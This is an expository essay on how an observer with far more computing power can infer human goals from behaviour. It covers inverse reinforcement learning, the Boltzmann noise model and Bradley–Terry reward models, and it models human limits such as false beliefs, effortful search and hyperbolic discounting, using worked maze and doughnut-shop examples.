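# Inferring human goals when the observer has far more computing power than the person observed

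## What a powerful observer has to work out about a limited agent

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do it constantly. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian step towards the kerb and glance left guesses that she means to cross, and slows down. Computer scientists would like machines to have the same ability because nobody can write down everything that people want, and a machine that could infer goals from behaviour would not need the full list. The task becomes harder in one respect when the machine can compute far more than the people it watches, because it has to explain the behaviour of people who miss things it would never miss.

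In *Humans*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths (2019) imagines a superintelligent system with far more computational resources than people have, which tries to infer their goals so that it can act accordingly. The system notices that nobody has cured cancer. If it expects people to act as well as it could, it will naturally conclude that they do not much mind cancer. Griffiths argues that their failure comes from cognitive limits and is no evidence of indifference, and that the system can recognize this only if it can simulate what an agent with tighter limits would do. He adds that people's inability to calculate the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a famous object in number theory, does not show that they have no interest in them.

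Griffiths also draws an example from parenting. He has two small children and spends much of his time trying to work out what they want from their very strange patterns of action. An adult who throws a shoe at the front door is probably angry with somebody, but a toddler who does it may want to go to the park. To work that out, a parent has to reason back from the action to the motive, using a model of how a toddler's mind works. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty for a superintelligent system, because every parent was once a child and the system will never have been a person.

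Still, people can do something like this for minds quite unlike their own. In the experiment in *Mental inference*, participants watched short videos in the style of a 1944 animation of moving geometric shapes and had to infer what was going on in the on-screen agent's mind. They could judge accurately from a few seconds of movement. *Mental inference* models this as a choice among several kinds of mind, each of which would make some movements likely and others unlikely.

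Human intuition about other people would nonetheless be a poor thing for a machine to copy wholesale. Under the classical theory of rational choice, an agent takes whatever action maximises expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), however hard that action is to compute. No real organism can do this. Griffiths reports that the theory is a terrible description of how people act but a good description of how they think *other* people will act. We therefore overrate one another's rationality, and a machine that copied our intuition would copy that mistake. The classical theory's one great merit is that it yields a prediction for any goal in any situation. Griffiths wants an equally general account of limited agents and proposes resource rationality, the idea that people make the best use of their limited computation, given the time and effort that thinking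 takes.

But limited computation does not explain every mistake people make. When Griffiths gave the talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people keep eating too much sugar and fat after learning that it harms them, and that this is not a failure of calculation. Griffiths agreed that he was not claiming to explain every case. An observer that knew exactly how much thinking a person could do would still need to know about cravings, and presumably about forgetfulness and false beliefs.

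### Policies, rewards and planners

It helps to have separate words for what a person does, what the person wants, and what connects the two. The *observer* is the system that infers goals, and the *agent* is the person, or simulated person, whose behaviour it watches.

An agent's *policy* is the full rule for what it does in every situation it might meet. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, representing how much the agent wants to take that action there. The *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, limits and biases. These definitions follow *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which expresses the relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. Any pair of planner and reward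 function that produces the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it.

The same policy can be decomposed into different pairs of goal and planner. Suppose a woman pays for a gym membership but goes straight home every evening. She may want to be fit but have a planner that fails when she is tired, or she may want an evening on the sofa and have a planner that works perfectly. A helpful machine should encourage her to go to the gym in the first case and leave her alone in the second, but her behavior is the same in both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity is general, so even perfect knowledge of a policy does not single out one decomposition.

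*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the standard technique for inferring the reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward and the machine finds a good policy by trial and error. This works well for chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but not for cleaning a table, where the reward at each moment is hard to put into numbers. IRL instead starts from the behaviour of someone who can already do the task and, given an assumption about the planner, computes a reward function that would account for it.

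Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and its older counterpart in economics, dynamic discrete choice. They describe both as inferring preferences on the assumption that people are rational, meaning that their choices over time maximise expected reward, given their beliefs. Random shocks account for behaviour that looks erratic. Economists often interpret these shocks as information that the person has and the analyst lacks, so a choice can look haphazard from outside and still be the best one available.

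The assumption does little harm with some tasks, such as getting across town, which most people do fairly well. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the recommendations built on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that systematic human error limits IRL on tasks that people do not find trivial, which would include curing cancer.

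An observer needs to know the agent's goal in order to do better than the agent, or to act sensibly in a situation the agent has never faced. Imitation learning copies what people do without inferring their goals, so it does not require judging whether their behaviour is any good. It is limited for the same reason, since a system that perfectly imitates people who cannot cure cancer will not cure cancer.

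Researchers who hoped to use inverse reinforcement learning to give AI systems human values saw early on that they could choose how to model human thinking. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, suggested inferring the preferences of a "rational or nearly rational" actor as one possible approach, and added that other methods could start from different models of the actor's thinking. The assumption of rationality has remained common, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour for often taking rational choice theory for granted.

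*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives a brief example of what can go wrong. A chess player makes a move that leads inevitably to defeat. A machine that watched the move and assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the player preferred to lose. The machine has analysed the position correctly, and its only error is to assume that the player did too.

### Inference through an assumed planner

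Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where that error enters. For an observer that watches some behaviour and wants to know the goal behind it, the rule reads:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(behaviour | goal, planner) × P(planner)

The sum runs over every planner that the observer considers possible. On the left is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the behaviour. To get it, the observer takes the probability it gave the goal beforehand. It then goes through the planners one at a time and asks how likely this behaviour would be from an agent with that goal and that planner, weights the answer by how probable the planner is, and adds the results. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the observer repeats the calculation for each goal and scales the results so that they sum to one. (In this form the rule supposes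 that what people want tells you nothing about how well they plan. If it does, P(planner) becomes P(planner | goal).)

Griffiths's demand for simulation applies to the middle term. To know how likely a mediocre player who wants to win is to make a losing move, the observer has to work out how such players choose their moves, which it cannot infer from its own view of the best move.

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until somebody supplies P(planner), so the formula cannot be used to infer a goal without it. An observer makes some assumption about planners even if its builders never considered them. If it assumes perfect rationality, it gives the flawless planner a probability of 1 and every other planner a probability of 0, which no evidence can raise. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* describes understanding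 other people's actions as an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not fix a single answer and the observer must add assumptions to reach one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) says that a correct model of the human is instrumental in identifying the reward function. It adds that earlier work on modelling suboptimal people treats a person's policy as fixed, whereas people learn as they go.

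### A maze with two exits

In an example adapted from *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023), an agent moves through mazes towards a blue star or an orange one. It picks orange when both are easy to find. When finding orange takes a harder search, it settles for blue, although the best route to orange is no longer than before. No reward function combined with perfect planning can produce both choices, but an agent that looks only a few steps ahead can make both.

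Suppose a maze has a blue exit close by and an orange exit that takes a long search to find. The agent is equally likely to prefer either exit and equally likely to plan deeply or shallowly, and its planning depth is independent of its preference. It follows its plan 90 per cent of the time and otherwise heads for the other exit. A deep planner can find either exit, but a shallow planner cannot find the orange one, so it plans for blue even if it prefers orange.

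The agent heads for blue.

A strict observer is certain that the agent plans deeply. Such an agent would take the observed action with probability 0.90 if it prefers blue. If it prefers orange, it would do so only by mistake, with probability 0.10. The observer initially considered the two preferences equally likely, so it now assigns probability 0.90 to the agent preferring blue.

A flexible observer allows for both kinds of planner. Like the strict observer, it expects an agent that prefers blue to head for blue with probability 0.90, whether the agent plans deeply or shallowly. If the agent prefers orange, the probability that it heads for blue is 0.10 with deep planning and 0.90 with shallow planning, which average to 0.50. The probability that the agent prefers blue is therefore 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50), or 0.64. Both observers are right to lean towards blue, but the strict one is far more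 confident than the evidence justifies.

The agent then enters a second maze, where both exits are visible and even a shallow planner can find either. It heads for the orange exit. The table shows what the flexible observer infers in each maze.

| Kind of agent | Probability at the start | Chance of heading for blue in the hard maze | Probability after the hard maze | Chance of heading for orange in the easy maze | Probability after both |
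|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers blue, plans deeply | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Prefers blue, plans shallowly | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Prefers orange, plans deeply | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Prefers orange, plans shallowly | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Only an agent that prefers orange and plans shallowly would do both things on purpose. Each of the other three kinds would have to make at least one mistake. Summing the relevant entries in the last column before rounding gives the flexible observer a probability of 0.83 for "prefers orange" and, by coincidence, 0.83 for "plans shallowly". The observer has learned about the agent's goal and limits from the same two runs, and it could hardly have learned about one without the other.

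The strict observer ends up at 0.50. Before the second run it had 0.90 on blue and 0.10 on orange, but that run is nine times as likely if the agent prefers orange, so the two pieces of evidence cancel exactly and the observer is back where it was before the agent moved. If the agent goes through the same pair of mazes again and behaves the same way, the flexible observer rises to 0.98 for orange, while the strict observer returns to 0.50, as it will after every further pair.

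The strict observer does worse still if the agent only ever meets hard mazes. After three runs to the blue exit, it is more than 99 per cent sure that the agent prefers blue. The flexible observer puts the probability at 0.67 and will never go above two thirds, however many hard mazes it sees, because a shallow planner that prefers orange behaves in them exactly as an agent that prefers blue does. It could distinguish the two once the situation changed to one where the agent's limits no longer mattered.

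The two observers would also differ in the help they gave. Jacob and colleagues suggest that a system which knew how far an agent could search might offer a well-placed hint at the start of the route. In the hard maze, the flexible observer would point the agent to orange, even though it has watched the agent walk to blue there. The strict observer would have no grounds for a hint in either direction. Inferring goals is attractive because it makes this kind of help possible, but the help is risky. The flexible observer gives "prefers orange" a probability of 0.83, so there is about a one in six chance that its hint sends the agent away from the exit it wanted.

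The flexible observer knew in advance that there were only two kinds of planner, exactly how each behaves, and that they were equally common. An observer of real people has no such list of planners. The result also depends on how common the observer takes each kind to be. If it had started by assuming that only one agent in ten plans shallowly, the same two runs would have led it to give orange a probability of 0.64. If it had assumed nine in ten, the probability would have been 0.89.

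Researchers disagree about how the observer should account for a person's mistakes. Some treat the person as nearly rational and the mistakes as random noise, usually assuming that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Others try to model how the person actually plans, including limits such as false beliefs, wavering resolve or a short horizon, and have the observer simulate this. Griffiths recommends this second approach. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals, however well the observer simulates the person. They hold that somebody has to add normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a plausible goal, because observation cannot supply them.

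## Treating people's mistakes as random noise

The simplest way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people usually choose what is better for them but occasionally choose something worse at random. An observer can then attribute a mistake to chance and wait to see what the person does next.

Treating mistakes as random noise has several advantages. It describes the agent's limits with a single number, so the observer needs no theory of psychology. It also counts each departure from a goal as evidence against that goal, which keeps the observer from reconciling almost any behaviour with almost any goal by invoking a different bias for every action. And random errors tend to cancel out as evidence accumulates, provided that people get more choices right than wrong.

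### The Boltzmann rule

The usual formula is the *Boltzmann rule*, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation and a is an action available in it. Q(s, a) is the action's value, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly these values influence the agent's choice. When β is close to 0, the agent picks almost uniformly at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that it takes the best action approaches 1.

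When there are only two actions, all that matters is β multiplied by the gap between their values. With β = 1, the agent picks the better action 62 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.5 more, 88 per cent if it is worth 2 more and 98 per cent if it is worth 4 more. (Doubling β and halving every reward would give the same percentages, so behaviour on its own reveals only the product of the two.)

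Under this rule, correct choices can also cancel out errors. Suppose an observer is deciding between a goal and its exact opposite, with β = 1 and a gap of 2 at every choice. A correct choice multiplies the odds on the true goal by e², about 7.4, and an error divides them by the same amount. If the agent makes nine correct choices and one error, the odds on the true goal are e¹⁶, or roughly nine million to one.

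### Where the exponential comes from

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exponential rule from the principle of maximum entropy. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers look for in a route. Suppose the observer knows only the averages of a driver's trips, such as the miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would produce those averages. Under the principle, the observer chooses the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, because any other would assume a preference that the data do not support. That distribution gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, a weighted sum of the route's features.

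This version of the rule applies to whole routes rather than single turns, and the two can give different probabilities. If there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two begin with the same turn, a driver who chooses among routes takes each with probability one third. A driver who chooses turn by turn according to Q takes the route that starts with a different turn half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, even though the routes are equally good. The "soft" version of Q that Rawat and Rust survey removes this discrepancy by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. They show that it gives the same choice probabilities as the economists' model of random shocks.

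Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. It predicted at least 90 per cent of the route correctly on 53 per cent of those trips, compared with 50 per cent for the turn-by-turn version and 43 per cent for predicting the fastest route. These are respectable results for a model with 22 road features, but they measure how well it predicts driving, which is easier to check than whether it has correctly inferred what drivers want.

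Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives a version of the argument that starts from human limits. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. Milli models this by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. If that is all the observer knows, the maximum-entropy distribution is again the Boltzmann rule, and each ε corresponds to one value of β. For a choice between two options whose rewards differ by 2, an average loss of 0.24 corresponds to β = 1. Larger losses correspond to a smaller β, which is negative for someone who does worse than chance.

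Both derivations establish what the observer should assume when it knows only certain averages, but neither shows that people err in this way. If the observer also knew that people get hard things wrong more often than easy ones, it would have to add that as a constraint, and the same principle would then give a different rule.

### Comparisons, corrections and the off switch

People reveal what they want in many ways besides doing a task themselves. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many of these as choices that follow the Boltzmann rule. To do this, they specify the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a *grounding function*, which translates each option into something the robot could do so that the observer can work out that option's reward.

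Take a person who switches off a robot halfway through a task. She had two options, to press the button or to leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to the robot doing what it has done so far and then standing still, while leaving it alone corresponds to the robot finishing what it had planned. The probability that she presses it is

P(off) = exp(β r(stop)) / [exp(β r(stop)) + exp(β r(carry on))]

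where r is the reward of the whole course of events. The robot can therefore learn from being switched off that its plan was probably a bad one. If she pushes the robot's arm aside instead, her options are all the pushes she could have given, and each corresponds to the path that the arm would have followed afterwards. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" corresponds to all the paths that stay off the rug.

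The same method lets an observer combine several kinds of evidence about one reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds, including ratings and demonstrations. But when the options are implicit, the observer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. If the woman could not reach the button, for example, her failure to press it is not evidence about whether she liked the plan.

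### The formula behind reward models

The most widely used case of the rule is a comparison between two options. Suppose somebody reads two answers from a chatbot, A and B, and says which is better. The Boltzmann rule gives A the probability exp(βr_A) / [exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)]. Dividing top and bottom by exp(βr_A) turns this into

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It is also the standard formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where engineers collect such judgements, fit a *reward model* that scores answers, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. To fit the reward model, they adjust its scores until the formula gives the collected judgements the highest possible probability. They usually leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. This is harmless if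 everyone judges with equal care, because scaling all the scores up or down has the same effect as changing β.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the formula to learn from people's comparisons of short video clips, but added the assumption that there is a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted chance of a mistake at 5 per cent or more, even when one clip is so much better than the other that the original formula would predict almost no mistakes.

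The formula was still standard in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the standard reward model follows it, and *CodeScaler* (2026) uses it to train a model that scores computer code. But it no longer covers every reward model. *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift towards *generative* reward models, which write out a critique or a chain of reasoning as part of judging an answer. Some of these keep the formula. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) has the model reason first but still trains it to make the recorded preferences probable under Bradley–Terry. These sources are research papers and guides, and the largest AI companies may train their own models differently.

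*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that the preferences now come from AI systems as well as from people. When an AI system is the judge, the formula describes that system's errors, but it does not explain where the errors come from, whether the judge is an AI or a person. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula from a model in which the score of each answer is random, so an engineer can use it as a convenient way to fit scores without believing anything about how people make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some of its defects, such as not allowing for ties and reducing every quality of an answer to one number.

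### Hard choices and easy ones

Under the Boltzmann rule, the chance of a mistake depends on the stakes but not on the difficulty of the choice. Suppose a chess player has β = 1 and her best move is worth 2 more than its only rival. The rule predicts that she will play it 88 per cent of the time, whether it is an obvious recapture or she needs seven moves of calculation to see why it is good. Jacob and colleagues point out that the rule uses the true value of each action and leaves out the effort of working out that value.

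A real player would presumably do much better with the recapture than with the long calculation. Suppose she finds the right move 99 per cent of the time in the recapture and 30 per cent of the time in the calculation. The recapture then requires a β of about 2.3, and the calculation requires one of about −0.4, which describes a player who somewhat prefers to lose. No positive β fits the 30 per cent, because random noise in a choice between two moves can't reduce the success rate below half. An observer that allows only a positive β can explain the 30 per cent only by concluding that she prefers the worse move.

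Jacob and colleagues simulated this problem with five agents that searched a maze to different depths, from 1 step to 20. A Boltzmann model correctly predicted 20 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 44 per cent for a model that inferred how far each agent could search. The fitted values of β did not differ significantly between the shallowest and deepest searchers, so the Boltzmann model did not capture search depth, the only way the agents differed. The comparison somewhat favoured the second model, because the researchers used its assumptions to generate the behaviour. The simulation shows that the Boltzmann rule can fail badly when limited search causes the mistakes, but not how often this happens with people.

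### The same mistake ten times

The rule also treats every mistake as independent of the others. Suppose the chess player has β = 1 and, in the same position in ten different games, chooses a move worth 2 less than the best one. The rule gives each error a probability of 12 per cent if she wants to win and 88 per cent if she wants to lose, so each error favours the second explanation by a factor of e². The observer multiplies the ten factors together and gets e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸ to 1, in favour of her wanting to lose. An observer that began with odds of a million to one that she wanted to win would end with odds of almost 500 to 1 that she wanted to lose.

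But perhaps she learned a bad move from a book years ago and has played it ever since. In that case the ten games repeat one mistake, so together they should shift the odds by a factor of about 7.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. Most people would expect her to take it again on the fifth day. But if the observer already knows that she wants the shortest route, the Boltzmann rule still predicts with high confidence that she will take the shortest one, because it doesn't use her past actions to predict her next one.

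Laidlaw and Dragan also tested the rule on records of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal of the game was known, so the rule only had to predict what players would do next, and in all three kitchens it did no better than random guessing. They conclude that if the rule cannot explain behaviour when the goal is known, an observer cannot use it to recover the right goal when the goal is unknown. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the broader criticism that people depart from optimal behaviour in systematic ways, for example through loss aversion and misjudged probabilities.

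### Letting β vary

One reply is that the trouble lies in using a single β for everything. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fit a separate β for each kind of feedback. To measure it, they ask a person to pursue a goal that the observer already knows and see how often the person goes wrong. In one study, seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved the inferences from steering but made little difference to those from the comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway.

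Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when these people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even with short-sighted people, an observer with the correct model of the bias often did much better. When β is uncertain, a low guess is safer, because overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. With β = 0.2, the chess player's ten errors give odds of about 55 to 1 for the wrong goal instead of 5 × 10⁸ to 1. But the odds grow with each error, and after fifty they are back to 5 × 10⁸ to 1.

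Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, goes further and replaces β with a function of the situation, β(s). This can represent a player who is reliable in simple positions and erratic in complicated ones, so it answers part of the objection about difficulty. It helps less with repeated errors. Suppose a player makes the same error ten times in one position, and the observer sets β to zero there. If she wants to win, the model now has her choosing at random between two moves, so ten identical errors have a probability of 1 in 1,024. If she wants to lose and β is high, they are almost certain. An observer free to choose the best β for each goal would still favour the wrong goal by about a thousand to one.

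Laidlaw and Dragan account for repeated mistakes by applying the exponential to entire policies, so that a person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one but then sticks to the one she has. Given four days of observations of the commuter, their model predicts that she will take the longer route on the fifth. In the game Overcooked, it predicted real players' actions nearly as well as a model trained on far more data to imitate people. However, they gave the model the goal of the game and left it to later work to show that it also infers goals better. They also still assume that people are close to optimal most of the time.

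The plain rule also works for some tasks, such as finding a way across a familiar city. People get most choices right in these tasks and their mistakes are small, so the noise cancels out, as expected under the simple view. But a narrow task with a clear goal doesn't guarantee this. Making soup in Overcooked is such a task, and the players still had habits that the rule could not predict.

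## Modelling false beliefs, inconsistency and limited attention

Behaviour that looks like noise can make sense to an observer that knows its cause. Suppose a woman waits at a bus stop for an hour on a public holiday because she does not know that the buses are not running. An observer that treats mistakes as noise must attribute the hour to a long run of random mistakes or conclude that she likes standing at bus stops. An observer that allows for false beliefs can treat the hour as good evidence that she wants a bus, because anyone who wanted a bus and expected one would wait.

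It is difficult to decide which limits to allow for. Psychologists have reported dozens of biases, and to avoid choosing among them after seeing what a person did, an observer needs a theory that predicts where the person will go wrong. Griffiths hopes that resource rationality can provide one.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, express the idea as a formula. In slightly simplified form, a resource-rational person uses the heuristic (the way of reaching a decision) that satisfies

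h* = argmax over h of { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] }

Here h ranges over the heuristics that a human brain can carry out, and "argmax" means the one that makes the expression in braces largest. The first term is the expected value to the person of the decision the heuristic produces. The second is the expected value the person gives up by spending time and attention on the heuristic instead of on something else.

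Suppose someone choosing where to have lunch can take the first decent place, which gives a meal worth 8 and takes 1 unit of mental effort, or compare every menu in the street, which gives a meal worth 9 and takes 3 units. After subtracting effort, taking the first place scores 7 and comparing menus scores 6. If the meals were worth three times as much, the scores would be 23 and 24, so comparing menus would be better. The formula therefore predicts that people choose more carefully when more is at stake or when choosing carefully takes less effort.

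Griffiths uses the formula to explain why people overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. To decide whether to go snorkelling, an ideal reasoner would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. That takes too long, so a real person imagines a few outcomes and judges by those. If she imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability, she will usually miss the rare disaster. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, she would have to imagine 38 games to be 99.9 per cent sure of including one in which she dies.

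A better method is to imagine each outcome with a probability proportional to its real probability multiplied by the size of its value, whether good or bad. If dying is worth −1,000 and surviving is worth 1, she will then imagine dying 99.5 per cent of the time, and imagining a single outcome will normally be enough to deter her. Griffiths reports that this method makes the estimate vary least from one set of imagined outcomes to the next. However, it also makes extreme events seem more likely than they are.

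An observer might see someone who loves snorkelling stay on the beach. If it assumes that she knows the odds of a shark attack, it has to conclude that she barely enjoys snorkelling or that she fears being killed by a shark far more than dying in other ways. If it knows how she samples to estimate the risk, it can attribute her choice to overestimating the danger, and it could help by telling her the real figure.

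People do not solve the formula each time they make a decision, because doing so would defeat its purpose. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions. They also allow for imperfect adaptation, since a heuristic can only suit what a person and her ancestors have had the chance to learn about the world. They write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They cite evidence that people depart from resource-rationality in at least one way, by gathering too much information before answering in simple perceptual tasks that reward both speed and accuracy.

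### Whose goals did evolution serve?

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an observer could in theory use resource rationality to work out which planners to expect, and so obtain the P(planner) that Bayes' rule requires. But this seems to them extremely difficult in practice. Somebody would have to work out which mental operations people can perform, how much time and effort each one takes, and which environments shaped their use, and a mistake in any of these could change which heuristic appears best.

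They also object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. If evolution selected a heuristic, it did so because the heuristic helped people's ancestors leave descendants. Eating all the sugar one could find was presumably a good rule when sugar was scarce. An observer that took this rule to be the best way to serve a person's goals would conclude that a dieter eating a doughnut wants the doughnut more than she wants to lose weight.

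This objection is strongest against biases that people inherit. A chess player learns which moves deserve a long look by winning and losing games, so her own goal has shaped that habit, and an observer could reasonably treat it as a good way of trying to win. The observer could not reasonably treat a craving as a good way of pursuing the person's goals. It cannot use resource rationality to tell these two kinds of habit apart, so it would need to learn the difference from somewhere else.

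Lieder and Griffiths's method starts by stating the problem that the person is trying to solve. In an experiment the psychologist has usually set this problem, so u is known and only h is unknown. An observer inferring goals does not know u either, so it would have to work out the best heuristic for every goal the person might have, and then find which pair of goal and heuristic best explains the behaviour.

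In much of the work on inference, researchers build only one or two well-documented human limits into the planner by hand, then test whether an observer can infer the planner's goals from its behaviour.

### Preferences that reverse up close

One of the best-documented limits concerns delay. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward R that is d steps away has a present value of

V = R / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts the future. Suppose k = 1 and someone is walking towards a restaurant where she will enjoy a meal worth 18. On the way, two steps before the meal, she will pass a shop that sells pastries worth 10. The table shows how the two compare as she gets closer.

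| Steps to the pastry | Value of the pastry now | Value of the meal now | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.25 | Meal |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.60 | Meal |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.50 | Pastry |
| 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | Pastry |

She sets out for the restaurant but ends up with a pastry, without learning anything new on the way. If a reward's value instead fell by a fixed percentage with each step of delay, the ratio between the two rewards' values would stay the same as she walked, and she would never change her mind.

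Her choice of route depends on whether she expects her preference to change. A *naive* planner assumes that she will feel the same at the shop door as she does now, so she takes the direct route and gives in. A *sophisticated* planner knows that she would give in, so she values the direct route as a trip to the pastry shop, at 1.67. If a detour around the shop adds two steps to the restaurant trip, she takes it, because the meal is then worth 18/10, or 1.80. If the detour adds three steps, the meal is worth only 1.64, so she takes the direct route and has the pastry.

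An observer that knows about discounting can use the naive planner's failure to set limits on how much she values the meal. Suppose it knows that the pastry is worth 10 and that k = 1, but not R, the value of the meal. She set off for the restaurant, so R/8 was more than 10/6, which means R is more than 13.3. She gave in at the door, so R/3 was less than 10, which means R is less than 30. The meal is therefore worth more to her than the pastry, even though she ate the pastry. An observer that ignored discounting would have concluded that the pastry was worth more.

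But the range depends on k. If k were 0.1, the same walk would imply that R is between 11.3 and 12. An observer that does not know how steeply she discounts must infer both k and her preferences at the same time.

### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an observer that allows for false beliefs and inconsistency when it infers preferences. They were concerned with cases like a man who smokes every day while wishing he could quit. A model that treats his smoking as an ordinary choice may predict his behaviour well and still get his values wrong.

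Their observer describes an agent by five things: how much it values each option, what it believes about the world, whether it discounts the future (and if so, whether naively or with foresight), how steeply it discounts, and how noisy its choices are. For each combination, the observer simulates the agent's planning and calculates how likely the agent would be to act as observed. It starts by treating all values within set limits as equally probable, then applies Bayes' rule to get a joint distribution over preferences, beliefs and biases. This distribution shows how a conclusion about one depends on the others. For instance, the observer might find that an agent prefers the restaurant if the agent is naive, and otherwise has probably made a mistake. The model still uses the Boltzmann rule for the remaining randomness.

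The examples take place in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and a second reward a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at the time but less satisfying afterwards.

Alice takes the shortest route to the café but stops on the way at the farther of two doughnut shops. If she had wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The observer concludes that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

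Beth has similar preferences but plans ahead, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. Here too, the observer can infer how her preference for the café balances against her discounting. If she cared little for the café, she would have gone straight for a doughnut, and if she cared a great deal, she could have walked past the doughnut shop without giving in.

When the observer is also unsure what Beth knows, another explanation becomes possible. Her longer route passes the noodle shop, which is closed. She may have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she strongly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

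In the last example, the observer sees one agent make three trips, two to the doughnut shop and one to the café by the long way round. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and can explain the trip to the café only as noise. The long detour makes the café preference more likely, because few people would walk so far out of their way to avoid a shop that did not tempt them.

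Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the streets and had gone to the café on earlier trips. They rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation highest as an explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the three most common kinds of explanation for each walk were the three that the model rated highest. It makes sense for the model to rank temptation lower here, since Alice gives in only if the value of the café falls within a fairly narrow range.

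In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent inferred that the agent preferred the café, compared with the model's 59 per cent. The reported margin of error is plus or minus 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each person gave a single answer, the margin would be about 14 points by the usual formula. The result is stronger evidence that people do not simply count visits than that they infer a preference for the café.

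None of these experiments had a true goal to check against, so nobody could tell whether the people's or the model's inferences were correct. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at inferring one another's goals in simple, familiar situations, which seems fair for a walk to lunch. But people tend to overrate one another's rationality, and an observer that matched their judgements perfectly would do the same. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority.

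### Acting sensibly on a wrong picture of the world

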